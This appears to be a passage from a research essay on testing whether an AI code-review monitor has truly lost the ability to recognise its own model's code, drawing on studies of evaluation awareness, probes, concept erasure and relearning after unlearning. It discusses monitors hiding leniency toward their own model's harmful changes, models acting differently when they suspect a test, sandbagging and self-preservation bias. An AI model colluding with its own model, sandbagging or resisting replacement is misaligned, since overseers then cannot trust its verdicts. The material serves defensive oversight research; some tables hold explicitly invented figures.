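Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether six open models internally distinguish tests from real use, and whether their answers show it. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tried the probe on real users' messages and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At its best layer, the probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7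 (0.5 is chance) in every model. But when the models answered 1,000 benchmark questions three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

The probe's score for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test when answering it. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. But steering four of the models along the probe's direction made them talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale. Strong steering may simply insert the topic into their answers, however. A developer who finds no remarks about tests in a monitor's reasoning has learned little about whether it noticed it was being tested.

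A probe can also respond to whether a prompt looks like a test rather than whether it is one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models. The best model distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best model scored only 0.622, and some that had done well fell to chance because they had mostly recognised the format of a benchmark. Probes of the models' internal signals stayed above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. Of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness, only one was significant.

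Telling the monitor that a case is real does not solve the problem. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer. Both announcements made the models more cautious, so neither reproduces how they behave without one.

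The models in these two studies are smaller and weaker than current frontier models, for which the best public evidence is in the developers' own documents. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness of being tested and of reasoning about grading, and that it did not always put these into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the measurements for that earlier model were too low, partly because reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out.

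### Suppressing the awareness

If the monitor behaves well because it suspects a test, steering against that suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic has tried this on several Claude models. In 2025 it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more misaligned (Hua, *Tim Hua's Shortform*). In Claude Opus 4.6, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but had limited effects on other tests (2026 system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Results for Mythos Preview were similar, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation (system card, summarized by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*). Deception rose more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, according to allthings.how, which reports that Anthropic considered the finding unresolved.

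Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would also protect it in real use. The four-cell test can help distinguish these explanations for a monitor. If suppression makes the refund monitor flag fewer harmful changes by every author, it has probably made the monitor less wary in general. If the flag rate falls only for changes written by its own model, the monitor was probably hiding leniency towards them.

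A null result is harder to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about replacing one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model made every decision twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same performance figures. The bias score is the share of decisions in which the model argued for keeping the current system when it was the current system and for replacing it when it was the replacement. Most models scored above 40%.

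The researchers suspected that some models had noticed the purpose of the test and were hiding part of the bias. They therefore steered two models to suppress evaluation awareness and, in a separate condition, to strengthen it.

| Model | Bias without steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

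Suppressing awareness did not raise the measured bias in either model, which Migliarini and colleagues take as evidence that awareness had not been hiding bias. The last column supports this interpretation for Nemotron. Strengthening awareness lowered its bias by almost 17 points and made it mention tests more often, so the score does respond to awareness, at least when the intervention is strong.

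But suppression may also have failed to remove the awareness. Nemotron mentioned a test in only 0.8% of its outputs before steering and 0.7% after, so these counts could hardly show whether the steering had worked. Steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about tests but had little effect on its unstated awareness. Qwen's results are even harder to interpret. Its bias fell in both directions, which suggests that steering disturbed it in some other way, and its scores varied by about 15 points between ordinary runs. Seeing no change after trying to suppress a monitor's awareness is therefore evidence against hidden leniency only if something other than the monitor's own remarks confirms that the awareness was gone.

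### Test cases drawn from real work

The developer can also make the tests harder to recognise, since invented scenarios are often easy to spot. Anthropic declined to report full results from its tests of blackmail and similar behaviour for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often labelled the scenarios as tests in its output and the tests were all variants of three stories. Rewording alone can change the outcome. In a forum comment on his own experiments, Henselmans reports that models almost always objected to harmful instructions in a published scenario but did so less consistently when he paraphrased it.

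For the refund monitor, the most realistic material is the worker's own past changes, with their real file names, half-finished comments and unrelated edits. The developer can replay a change that later turned out to be harmful, or plant a flaw in a sound one. Replayed cases are genuine but few, and they include only flaws that somebody caught. The developer can create many more cases by planting flaws, but the planted part may look out of place. To test for this, the developer can use the same method to make harmless edits to some past changes, then see whether a classifier can tell them from untouched ones. If it can, the monitor may be able to as well. Even if it can't, the monitor might notice something the classifier missed. No published study appears to have compared a monitor's flag rates on planted and real cases.

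Another option is to change what the monitor believes about oversight. *Propensities Please* (2026) trains models on synthetic documents to expose those whose good behaviour depends on expecting a check. In its sandbagging test, the model answers harmless data-analysis questions but is told that they measure its ability to sabotage research, and that a high score will lead to training that removes this ability and weakens the model. A model that believes this has a reason to fail, while one that doubts it should answer as well as it can. Comparing their scores can show a propensity to sandbag, but not that the model sandbagged on some other test. The method also requires additional training, so the developer would be testing a modified copy of the monitor. A monitor that did not accept the new belief would pass.

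The developer can have independent reviewers audit a random sample of the real changes that the monitor has already passed. Nothing in a change can reveal that it will be audited, because the sample is drawn only after the monitor has judged it. If the monitor knows about the audits and therefore judges every change carefully, the developer gets the behavior they wanted for as long as the audits continue.

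The drawback is that people have to review many changes. If one in 1,000 of the changes the monitor passes hides a serious flaw, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no serious flaws 37% of the time. Measuring an authorship gap this way would take many thousands of reviews, and the reviewers would have to find flaws that the monitor had missed or excused.

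## Testing the monitor's internal state

Every test so far has relied on the monitor's outputs, either its answers about authorship or its verdicts on changes, and a scheming monitor could choose both strategically. A developer who has the monitor's weights can also record its activations as it reads and look for signs of authorship in them. This tests the internal-signal claim, that the activations no longer hold a trace of authorship that could affect a verdict. Probes can find such a trace, but to learn whether it affects verdicts, the developer has to change the activations and see whether the verdicts change too.

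### Training a fresh probe

A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

It predicts "own model" when the score is positive. The monitor itself doesn't change, and nobody has to ask it about authorship.

The developer starts with matched texts, which here are code changes of similar length and quality, written for the same tasks by the worker and by other authors. The treated monitor reads each change under its normal review instructions while the developer records its activations at every layer. The instructions affect what information the activations contain. When Zhou and colleagues added a question about authorship to the prompt, plots of one model's final layer showed its own texts further from the rest, while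 human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart.

The developer also has to choose which tokens to record. Ardoin and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, and their classifier worked about equally well at every layer after the first. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) instead trained probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Both are worth recording, because the average covers what the monitor represents as it reads, while the last position covers what has reached the point where it gives a verdict.

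A linear probe trained on a few hundred texts can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, because activations contain thousands of numbers per token. Only its accuracy on new texts counts. Laubrock held out whole groups of texts from the same source, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic. For code, this means keeping all versions of a task on the same side of the split. The developer should also train a probe on shuffled labels. This probe should score about 50% on held-out texts, and a higher score means the procedure has a fault, such as near-duplicates on both sides of the split.

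A harder control is a classifier that never sees the monitor's activations. Laubrock trained several, using word frequencies, short sequences of characters, or simple statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The word-based classifiers also separated human from AI texts well. A successful probe may therefore be detecting only vocabulary. The monitor could still use vocabulary as a cue, but the probe's success would not show that the monitor has identified the author.

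New domains and new authors make the test more demanding. Ardoin and colleagues report that classifiers trained on one area of news also worked on others, but the other author was always human. Distinguishing a model's text from another model's is harder. When Zhou and colleagues' classifier supplied the answers, Qwen3-8B was right 99.5% of the time when the other author was human and 65.7% of the time when it was Llama-3.1-8B. The developer should keep at least one competing model out of the probe's training, because a probe trained against a single competitor may have learned that competitor's style instead of the worker's.

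The table gives invented results for the refund monitor, as the percentage of held-out changes classified correctly.

| Classifier | Untreated copy | Treated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe, familiar kinds of task and authors | 94 | 91 |
| Fresh probe, new kinds of task and authors | 82 | 78 |
| Untreated copy's probe, new kinds of task and authors | 82 | 57 |
| Word frequencies only, new kinds of task and authors | 63 | 63 |
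| Fresh probe, shuffled labels | 50 | 51 |

The fresh probe loses only 4 points on new tasks and authors, so the treatment has left most of the signal in place. The probe has to be fresh because the signal has mostly moved to a different direction in the activations. A developer who reused the untreated copy's probe would see a fall from 82 to 57% (third row) and might conclude that the signal had nearly gone.

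### What a probe result supports

A successful probe shows that the monitor's internal state contains information about authorship, but not that its verdicts depend on that information. Laubrock asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their chat-trained versions, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. The models often rated the AI texts as more human.

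In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers shifted in the direction the labels implied, while probe results on the text itself changed little. Training a monitor to say "I cannot tell" may well likewise change its answers but leave the old representation in place. This is an extrapolation, because these models were distinguishing human from AI writing rather than their own writing from another model's.

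A model may rely on information somewhere other than where it is easiest to read. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting concepts from activations, removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer at a time of BERT, an older language model. Removing it at layer 11 did the most harm, although probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers. G. and Lindsey likewise found representations of entropy that were easy to decode, but steering along them barely changed the entropy of the model's predictions.

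A failed probe rules out only what that kind of probe can read, at the layers and positions the developer tried. Suppose the monitor's activations along some direction are +2 half the time and −2 the other half for code its own model wrote, and 0 for all other code. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe finds nothing, but a rule that checks the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The developer should therefore also try a small neural network as a probe. A failure means more if the same kind of probe succeeded on the untreated copy, but it still isn't decisive. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception completely missed one of the two sandbaggers.

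A probe used in the suppression training is no longer an independent test. That training rewarded the monitor for a low probe score, which it could reach by losing the information or by encoding it in a form the probe does not detect. A new probe of the same type is a better check, but it may miss the same encodings. Some probe types, layers and authors should therefore be kept out of the training for use in testing.

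### Outputs, output probabilities and probes compared

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied eight methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from language models. They used questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. They measured the remaining knowledge in three ways: the answer the model wrote, the option letter it gave the highest probability, and probes trained to read the correct answer from its activations. They report the output probabilities for all eight methods and compare all three measures for two, RMU and ELM.

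Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU, the letter it gave the highest probability was right 30% of the time, and probes found no meaningful information at any layer. The model wrote a valid letter for only 37% of the questions, so only 14% of its written answers were right, a score far below chance that could look like deliberate avoidance. When it wrote no valid letter, its highest-probability letter was right 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

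However, 39% of the valid answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the probes finding nothing. Jang and colleagues see this as some evidence that unlearning mainly suppresses answers, though they still count RMU among the more robust methods. The valid answers may also have come from the questions that unlearning affected least.

ELM at first looked about as effective as RMU. The model scored roughly 30% by both written answers and output probabilities, and most of its answers were valid. Jang and colleagues then changed the prompt without changing the question. Accuracy rose to 57.3% by written answers and 57.1% by output probabilities, and the answers could now also be decoded with the probes. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Four of them had also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, so part of their apparent robustness may come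 from general damage to the model.

With ELM, the written answers and output probabilities agreed under both prompts, but under the first prompt both were misleading. Adding more measures under the same prompt therefore strengthens the evidence less than one might expect. The refund monitor's developer should repeat the probe tests with different review instructions and code formats. They should also count invalid answers separately before treating a score below chance as a sign of hidden recognition.

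### Linear concept erasure

A developer who finds a trace of authorship can try to delete it and see what happens. Linear concept erasure edits a model's activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them any better than a constant guess would. *LEACE* calls this condition linear guardedness and proves that it holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every class:

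E[h | own model] = E[h | other author]

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of activations, so if two groups have the same average activations, every linear classifier gives them the same average score.

Many edits would satisfy the condition. The paper's method finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here *μ* is the overall average. *W* rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, *P* picks out the part that varies with authorship, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two classes, the edit removes a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out a steering vector is the same operation when the activations are already standardised, so that *W* leaves them unchanged. Activations in a real monitor are not standardised, so the two edits will generally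 differ.

The guarantee covers every linear classifier trained with a convex loss, including the usual linear probes, but only on the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe fitted to that same data will score exactly at chance by construction, so its score is no evidence about new data. The guarantee also excludes nonlinear classifiers, so the edit would leave the +2 and −2 example above unchanged. This gap is serious because the monitor's later layers are nonlinear. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations is not feasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

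Deleting the concept at one layer may not be enough either, because later layers can reconstruct it from the remaining information. The paper's remedy, concept scrubbing, edits the layers in order, starting with the first, and fits each edit to the activations produced by the earlier edits.

He and colleagues describe another omission that matters for monitors. They erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube from image models' numerical summaries of chest X-rays. Across all patients, an attacker using the erased summaries was worse at detecting a tube than one who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect tubes from the summaries.

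A linear probe for authorship could miss a signal that depends on whether the code is harmful. Suppose that, along one direction, the monitor's activations are +1 for its own model's harmful code, −1 for its own model's harmless code and 0 for all code by others. In a balanced set, the averages for the two authors are equal, so a linear probe trained on the whole set finds nothing. Among harmful code alone, the same direction identifies the author every time, and a colluding monitor would need to pick out its own model's harmful code. The developer should therefore train separate probes on harmful and harmless code. He et al. also provide a version of the edit that equalises the averages within each class of task.

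### Restoring the signal

In the first causal test, the developer checks whether the treated monitor would still be lenient if its old sense of authorship came back. The developer takes the self-recognition vector from the untreated copy, adds it to the treated monitor's activations while the monitor reads each change, and repeats the four-cell test of verdicts. If the monitor now flags fewer harmful changes, the treatment may have only suppressed the self-recognition signal and left intact the link between that signal and lenient verdicts.

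If the developer adds the vector only to the worker's changes, the test itself labels those changes for the monitor, and any monitor that responds to the vector will show a gap. Adding the vector to every change avoids this, but then the gap may stay closed even if the link is intact. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the vector made the model claim a text regardless of who had written it, so the monitor would probably flag fewer changes from the worker and from others alike. The developer should check the flag rates for the worker's changes and for other changes separately, as well as the gap between them.

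The gap could also return because the vector has created a new bias. Since the vector responds most to cheerful, conversational text, adding it might make a code change seem more benign for reasons unrelated to authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery checked its effect on an unrelated question, but not on judgements of risk. One check is to add the vector to a comparable model that never had an authorship gap, or to use that model's own version if its activations are arranged differently. If that model's flag rates fall just as much, the vector itself is probably causing the leniency.

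In one of Ackerman and Panickssery's datasets, how strongly the model's own texts activated the vector correlated at only 0.11 with the probability that the model claimed them. A push strong enough to make the monitor claim a text nearly every time may therefore also put it in a state that never occurs in ordinary reading.

A gentler version restores, for each change, only as much of the signal as the untreated copy has when it reads that change:

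h′ = h + (h₀ · v − h · v) v

where *h* comes from the treated monitor, *h₀* from the untreated copy at the same token, and *v* is the vector scaled to length 1. No authorship labels enter the calculation, so a gap can return only if the original signal differed between the two authors' changes. Laubrock exchanged whole activations between versions of a model in a similar way. From the middle layers onwards, the activations at positions after the text carried the change in the model's answers, while those of the text itself did not. The developer should therefore restore the signal at the review question as well as in the code. No published study appears to have tried this on a monitor's verdicts.

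Adding random vectors of equal length shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the activations. Laubrock used 100 controls in steering experiments. Half were random directions chosen from those along which the activations vary most. The other half were differences between the averages of two random halves of the same class of texts, which resemble a real authorship vector but contain no information about authorship. If the real vector has a larger effect than all 100 controls, the *p*-value is 1/101, or about 1%. Laubrock also recorded how many of the shifted texts stayed within the range that ordinary texts cover. The same check on the monitor would show whether the steering is unnaturally strong.

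### Removing what remains

The second causal test does the reverse of the first. The developer fits the erasure to the treated monitor's activations on one set of texts, applies it while the monitor reviews a different set, and compares the verdicts with and without it. As a control, the developer erases a random direction instead, which removes the same number of dimensions.

*LEACE* used random erasure as such a control when removing part-of-speech information from several language models. For LLaMA 7B, prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text before any erasure, 0.69 after random erasure, and 1.73 after part-of-speech erasure. An older, less precise method raised the loss to 3.24. A crude edit can therefore exaggerate how much a model depends on a concept, because it also destroys other useful information.

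The developer should first try the erasure on the untreated copy. If it narrows that copy's 25-point authorship gap, the test can detect reliance on the signal. If the gap stays at 25 points, the bias may come from a shared blind spot or a nonlinear signal, and finding no change in the treated monitor would be weak evidence that its self-recognition was removed.

Before erasure, the treated refund monitor flags 79% of its own model's harmful changes and 80% of the others. If both rates stay within the margin of error after erasure, the monitor's verdicts on these cases don't seem to rely on the linear trace of authorship, even though a probe can detect it. If both rates drop, the erasure has probably damaged the monitor's ability to find flaws, and random erasure may show whether any edit of that size would cause the same damage.

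It would be more troubling if the rate for the monitor's own model fell from 79% to 65% while the other rate stayed at 80%. That would mean the monitor had been using authorship to reach its even-handed verdicts. Training on verdicts could cause this by teaching the monitor to recognise its own model's work and judge it more strictly, cancelling the old bias on the tested cases. The one-point gap would be real, but self-recognition would not have been removed, and the two biases might not cancel out on a new kind of flaw.

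### Output entropy on own and other text

Probes and the self-recognition vector may miss the implicit route, in which a monitor predicts its own model's text with more confidence. The entropy of its next-token predictions provides a separate check that needs neither a trained classifier nor an answer from the monitor. The developer averages the entropy over the tokens of each change and compares the two authors. Some code is easier for any model to predict, so the comparison also needs a reference model that wrote neither set:

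entropy advantage = (monitor's entropy on other − on own) − (reference model's entropy on other − on own)

where "own" means the worker's changes in both brackets. Suppose the untreated copy averages 0.64 nats on the other author's changes and 0.40 on the worker's, while the reference model averages 0.65 and 0.61. The advantage is 0.24 − 0.04, or 0.20 nats. If the treated monitor averages 0.62 and 0.43, its advantage is 0.19 − 0.04, or 0.15 nats, so three quarters of the implicit signal has survived.

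The changes should appear in their deployment format, because G. and Lindsey found that chat formatting lowers entropy regardless of who wrote the text. The copy with unrelated training should take the same test. Recognition by the explicit route would still be possible if the advantage were small, and even a large advantage would not show that verdicts depend on it.

To test for that dependence, the developer could steer the monitor along G. and Lindsey's representation of surprise and check whether its flag rates change more than they do with random vectors. Even a clear effect would need careful interpretation, because code is sometimes unexpected because it is wrong, and a good monitor may reasonably treat surprise as a warning, whoever wrote the change.

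## Testing whether the ability returns under retraining

An ability can survive in a monitor's weights without showing up in its activations on the texts the developer tried. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of models treated with RMU, where probes found little of the hazardous knowledge but some prompts could still draw it out. The relearning claim, that self-recognition does not return easily when someone retrains the monitor, covers this kind of latent ability.

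How quickly self-recognition returns under retraining is evidence of whether the treatment removed it or only concealed it. If the treatment only taught the monitor to withhold what it recognises, a little training should undo that. If the ability is gone, the monitor has to learn the worker's style again and learn that this style counts as its own, which should take about as much training as learning to recognise any other author.

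To run a relearning test, the developer copies the treated monitor and trains the copy on a few texts with the correct author labels. The test texts come from a different domain so that the copy can't succeed by remembering topics. For example, the developer could train on documentation and test on code changes. The developer repeats this with fresh copies and more examples each time, and plots accuracy against the number of examples. Afterwards the developer deletes every copy, because the training may have restored the ability that the treatment was meant to remove.

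### When retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a result from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues. A model correctly answered 64.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Unlearning with RMU reduced this to 29.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Retraining on just five examples then raised it to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. The five examples came from the retain set, the material the model was supposed to keep. They could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so the model probably still had most of the knowledge after unlearning.

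Feng and colleagues nevertheless argue that many relearning results are inconclusive, because retraining can also add knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions about 200 fictitious authors from a common unlearning benchmark, then tested it on other questions from the same set. Phi-1.5 came out before anyone had invented these authors, so it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. Its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly, apparently because the invented biographies share patterns that a model can learn. In a treated model, the same rise would have looked like returning knowledge. The sandbagging game had a similar problem, since training on a single correct answer also raised some honest models' scores.

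The format of the retraining examples also matters. Feng and colleagues retrained one model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned on running text, using both formats for each. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the retraining used the same format as the unlearning. Retrained models regained their original accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but not when scored by the probabilities of the answers' full wording. The shortfall was clearest for models treated with NPO, a method that trains a model to give unwanted answers a low probability. A developer who tries only one format and sees no recovery therefore has little evidence that the ability is gone.

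Optimised prompts seem to avoid the problem, since they leave the weights alone. Here a search program looks for a string of tokens that makes a treated model answer correctly. But such a string can carry information of its own. In one experiment, strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 brought a treated model to nearly 55% on roughly 1,300 four-option questions. Feng and colleagues compared the information in that many correct answers with the capacity of the string:

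answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string has room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contained them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and guessing alone would have got a quarter of the answers right. A further experiment by Feng and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, used it to find a string, and gave that string to the model as it was before this training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain may come from a better habit of choosing letters. In another test, prompts of this kind scored 53.9% when the researchers took the model's most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

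Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection, meaning that a test should put as little new information as possible into the model it examines. They also recommend setting a fixed information budget for each test and reporting it, though they admit that current ways of measuring the information are rough. By this standard, the five-example result is good evidence of hidden knowledge, much stronger than evidence from retraining on hundreds of closely related questions.

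### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger had already found a way to retrain a model on many examples without teaching it the answers to the test. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After a model has unlearned all of them, they retrain it on one part, T, and test it on the rest, V. The retraining can teach the model to stop withholding facts of this kind, but T doesn't reveal the answers in V.

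Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a treatment has removed that fact, the treated weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the true year been 1949. Writing *Y* for the answer and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after treatment, the condition is that the two share no information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

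The retraining test approximates this. Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and compared each treated model with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

For knowledge from pretraining, every tested unlearning method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This held even though the unlearning used plain text and the retraining used multiple-choice questions.

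The result was different for random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before removing them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but two other methods had rates below 35%. Guessing among four options would give a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods left little sign of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently learned facts are more superficial and easier to remove. A developer who teaches a model an ability in order to practise removing it may therefore overestimate how well the removal works.

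The birthdays also provided the control that Phi-1.5 failed, since a model that had never learned them reached a best score of only 31.2% on V when trained on T. In a harder check, Deeb and Roger trained a model to withhold particular people's birthdays that they knew were still in its weights. Retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. They warn that the test could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, because uncovering one fact would then not uncover the others.

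*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) refines the comparison by running the same test on many saved versions of each treated model and comparing versions that had almost the same accuracy before retraining. Otherwise, it would be hard to compare a rise from 25 to 60% with a rise from 45 to 60%. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores image models by how long they take to relearn. It also examines how the retraining step size affects this score, which is a reason to use the same settings for every model. If a treatment maximises this delay, as the title describes, the delay can no longer serve as an independent test of that treatment.

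Retraining text may need little in common with the forgotten material to bring an ability back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that retraining moved treated models' answers closer to their original ones even when the text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Meaningless Latin filler text had a slight effect. Filler cannot teach facts, but it might bring the answers closer by making a damaged model write more normally. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the grammatical form of the text, as the overlooked cause of such failures. If that holds for monitors, a routine update containing questions with the same form as "Did you write this?" could restore self-recognition without mentioning authorship. The developer should therefore also train a copy of the monitor on the data planned for the next update and repeat the recognition tests.

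The division into T and V does not work for self-recognition. Deeb and Roger say their test cannot evaluate the removal of a capability such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with the others. Self-recognition has the same problem, since each labelled example of the worker's style helps the monitor recognise others. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal also fails here, because the monitor is a copy of the model that writes the worker's text, and its weights can't be independent of that style while it remains a useful copy. If self-recognition returns after retraining, the developer can therefore conclude little until they know how fast a monitor without the ability would have learned it.

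### Models that never had the ability

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show how much the interpretation of a retraining test can change when the model is compared with one trained from scratch without the forgotten material. They studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as one of the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They retrained only the last layer, using only synthetic inputs, and tested whether the classifier could recognise the forgotten class.

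| Classifier | Accuracy on the missing class before | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 33% |
| Treated with Finetune | 0% | 32% |
| Treated with DELETE | 0% | 95% |

In the first row, a classifier that had never seen the class reached 33%, because features learned from other objects also help to separate a new one. Without this baseline, both treatments would seem to have left something behind. Finetune, which only continues training on the classes to be kept, shows no excess over the baseline on average, but DELETE clearly exceeds it.

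Dehghani and colleagues also check that the recovery doesn't come at the expense of the other classes, since a classifier could "recover" a class by assigning everything to it. Their relearning score combines the gain on the forgotten class, *R*_f, with the share of performance preserved on the others, *R*_r:

RS = 2R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r)

RS is high only if both of its parts are high. The score of the classifier trained from scratch is then subtracted. For a monitor, balanced accuracy already gives no credit for claiming every text as its own.

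Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed kinds of image from generative models and then retrained them on those images. On handwritten digits, the treated model relearned more slowly than one trained only on the retained data. On photographs of faces, it relearned faster, so the removed images were still encoded in it. Mandal and Gottwald regard the slower relearning on digits as a sign of successful unlearning. It could also mean that the treatment left an obstacle to relearning, because a model that had only forgotten the images should learn them about as fast as one that never saw them.

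### Whether internal change predicts recovery

Retraining many copies is expensive, so it would help if some internal measurement could predict the result. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for a difference between models that had lost a fact and models that were suppressing it. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation *h* by the effect of a small change in *h* on the answer's probability *P*:

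A = h × ∂P/∂h

Neurons with positive *A* push the model towards the answer, and those with negative *A* push it away. Genuine forgetting should weaken the positive influences. But in most of the models Yang and colleagues treated, the neurons that supported the answer were largely intact, and the main change was stronger inhibition from other neurons.

They then retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts, which concerned celebrities, and tested the rest. Accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 68% for a Llama model treated with gradient ascent, a method that trains a model to get the unwanted facts wrong. It rose to 18% after NPO and 15% after the researchers' own method, which penalises new negative influences. Accuracy started at zero because the researchers kept only the questions that the treated model had answered wrongly. Each question had three options, so a model that guessed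 afresh would get a third of them right. The 68% is therefore evidence of recovery, but the 18% and 15% are not. Retraining on 1,000 unrelated instructions also gave no evidence of recovery, since none of the treated Llama models then scored above about 33%.

The models that recovered least also changed least internally during retraining. The correlation between influences before and after retraining was 0.99 for the researchers' method, 0.87 for NPO and 0.73 for gradient ascent. But a fourth method had about the same correlation as NPO and recovered to 48%. The correlation can also be calculated only after retraining, so it can help explain the test's result but cannot replace the test.

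Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the change before any retraining. For each parameter *θ*ᵢ they averaged the squared slope of the model's prediction error *L* over the forgotten texts:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They then calculated how much unlearning had shifted these sensitivities, as a percentage of their original size. Across 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with larger shifts tended to recover more hazardous knowledge after retraining (a rank correlation of 0.65). In these models, a larger internal change was therefore not a sign of more thorough removal.

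Much of that correlation comes from three treatments that barely changed the model and removed nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Five others shifted the sensitivities by 6.1 to 7.6%, yet recovery ranged from 6 to 30 percentage points. These five had also caused different amounts of forgetting to begin with. The last three damaged the model so badly that it could relearn almost nothing, which might look like excellent resistance from the relearning score alone. These three stood out because they shifted the sensitivities by more than 11% on ordinary text as well.

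Ataee and Triantafillou do not treat a large shift as proof of durable removal. For the refund monitor, measuring the shift is more useful as a check for damage. If the treatment has changed the monitor's sensitivities on unrelated code as much as on authorship questions, slow relearning is poor evidence that the treatment removed self-recognition in particular.

### A proposed test for self-recognition

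No published study appears to have run a relearning test on suppressed self-recognition, so this design is a proposal. It replaces the independent facts with a comparison between two authors. The developer makes two copies of the treated refund monitor and trains the first to answer "mine" to the worker's text and "not mine" to text by several other models. The second copy gets the same training, except that text by a single foreign author replaces the worker's. The foreign author's text should match the worker's in length and quality, and an outside classifier should distinguish each from the other models' text equally well.

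Both copies have to unlearn answering "I cannot tell", and both are trained with the same settings. The table gives invented figures for balanced accuracy on code changes after training on other kinds of text.

| Labelled examples | Copy learning to claim the worker's text | Copy learning to claim the foreign author's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 51% |
| 40 | 80% | 56% |
| 100 | 82% | 66% |
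| 400 | 84% | 80% |

The copy trained on the worker's text reaches 80% after 40 examples, and the other copy needs 400. The head start, or savings, is

savings = 1 − (examples needed for own text / examples needed for foreign text) = 1 − 40/400 = 90%

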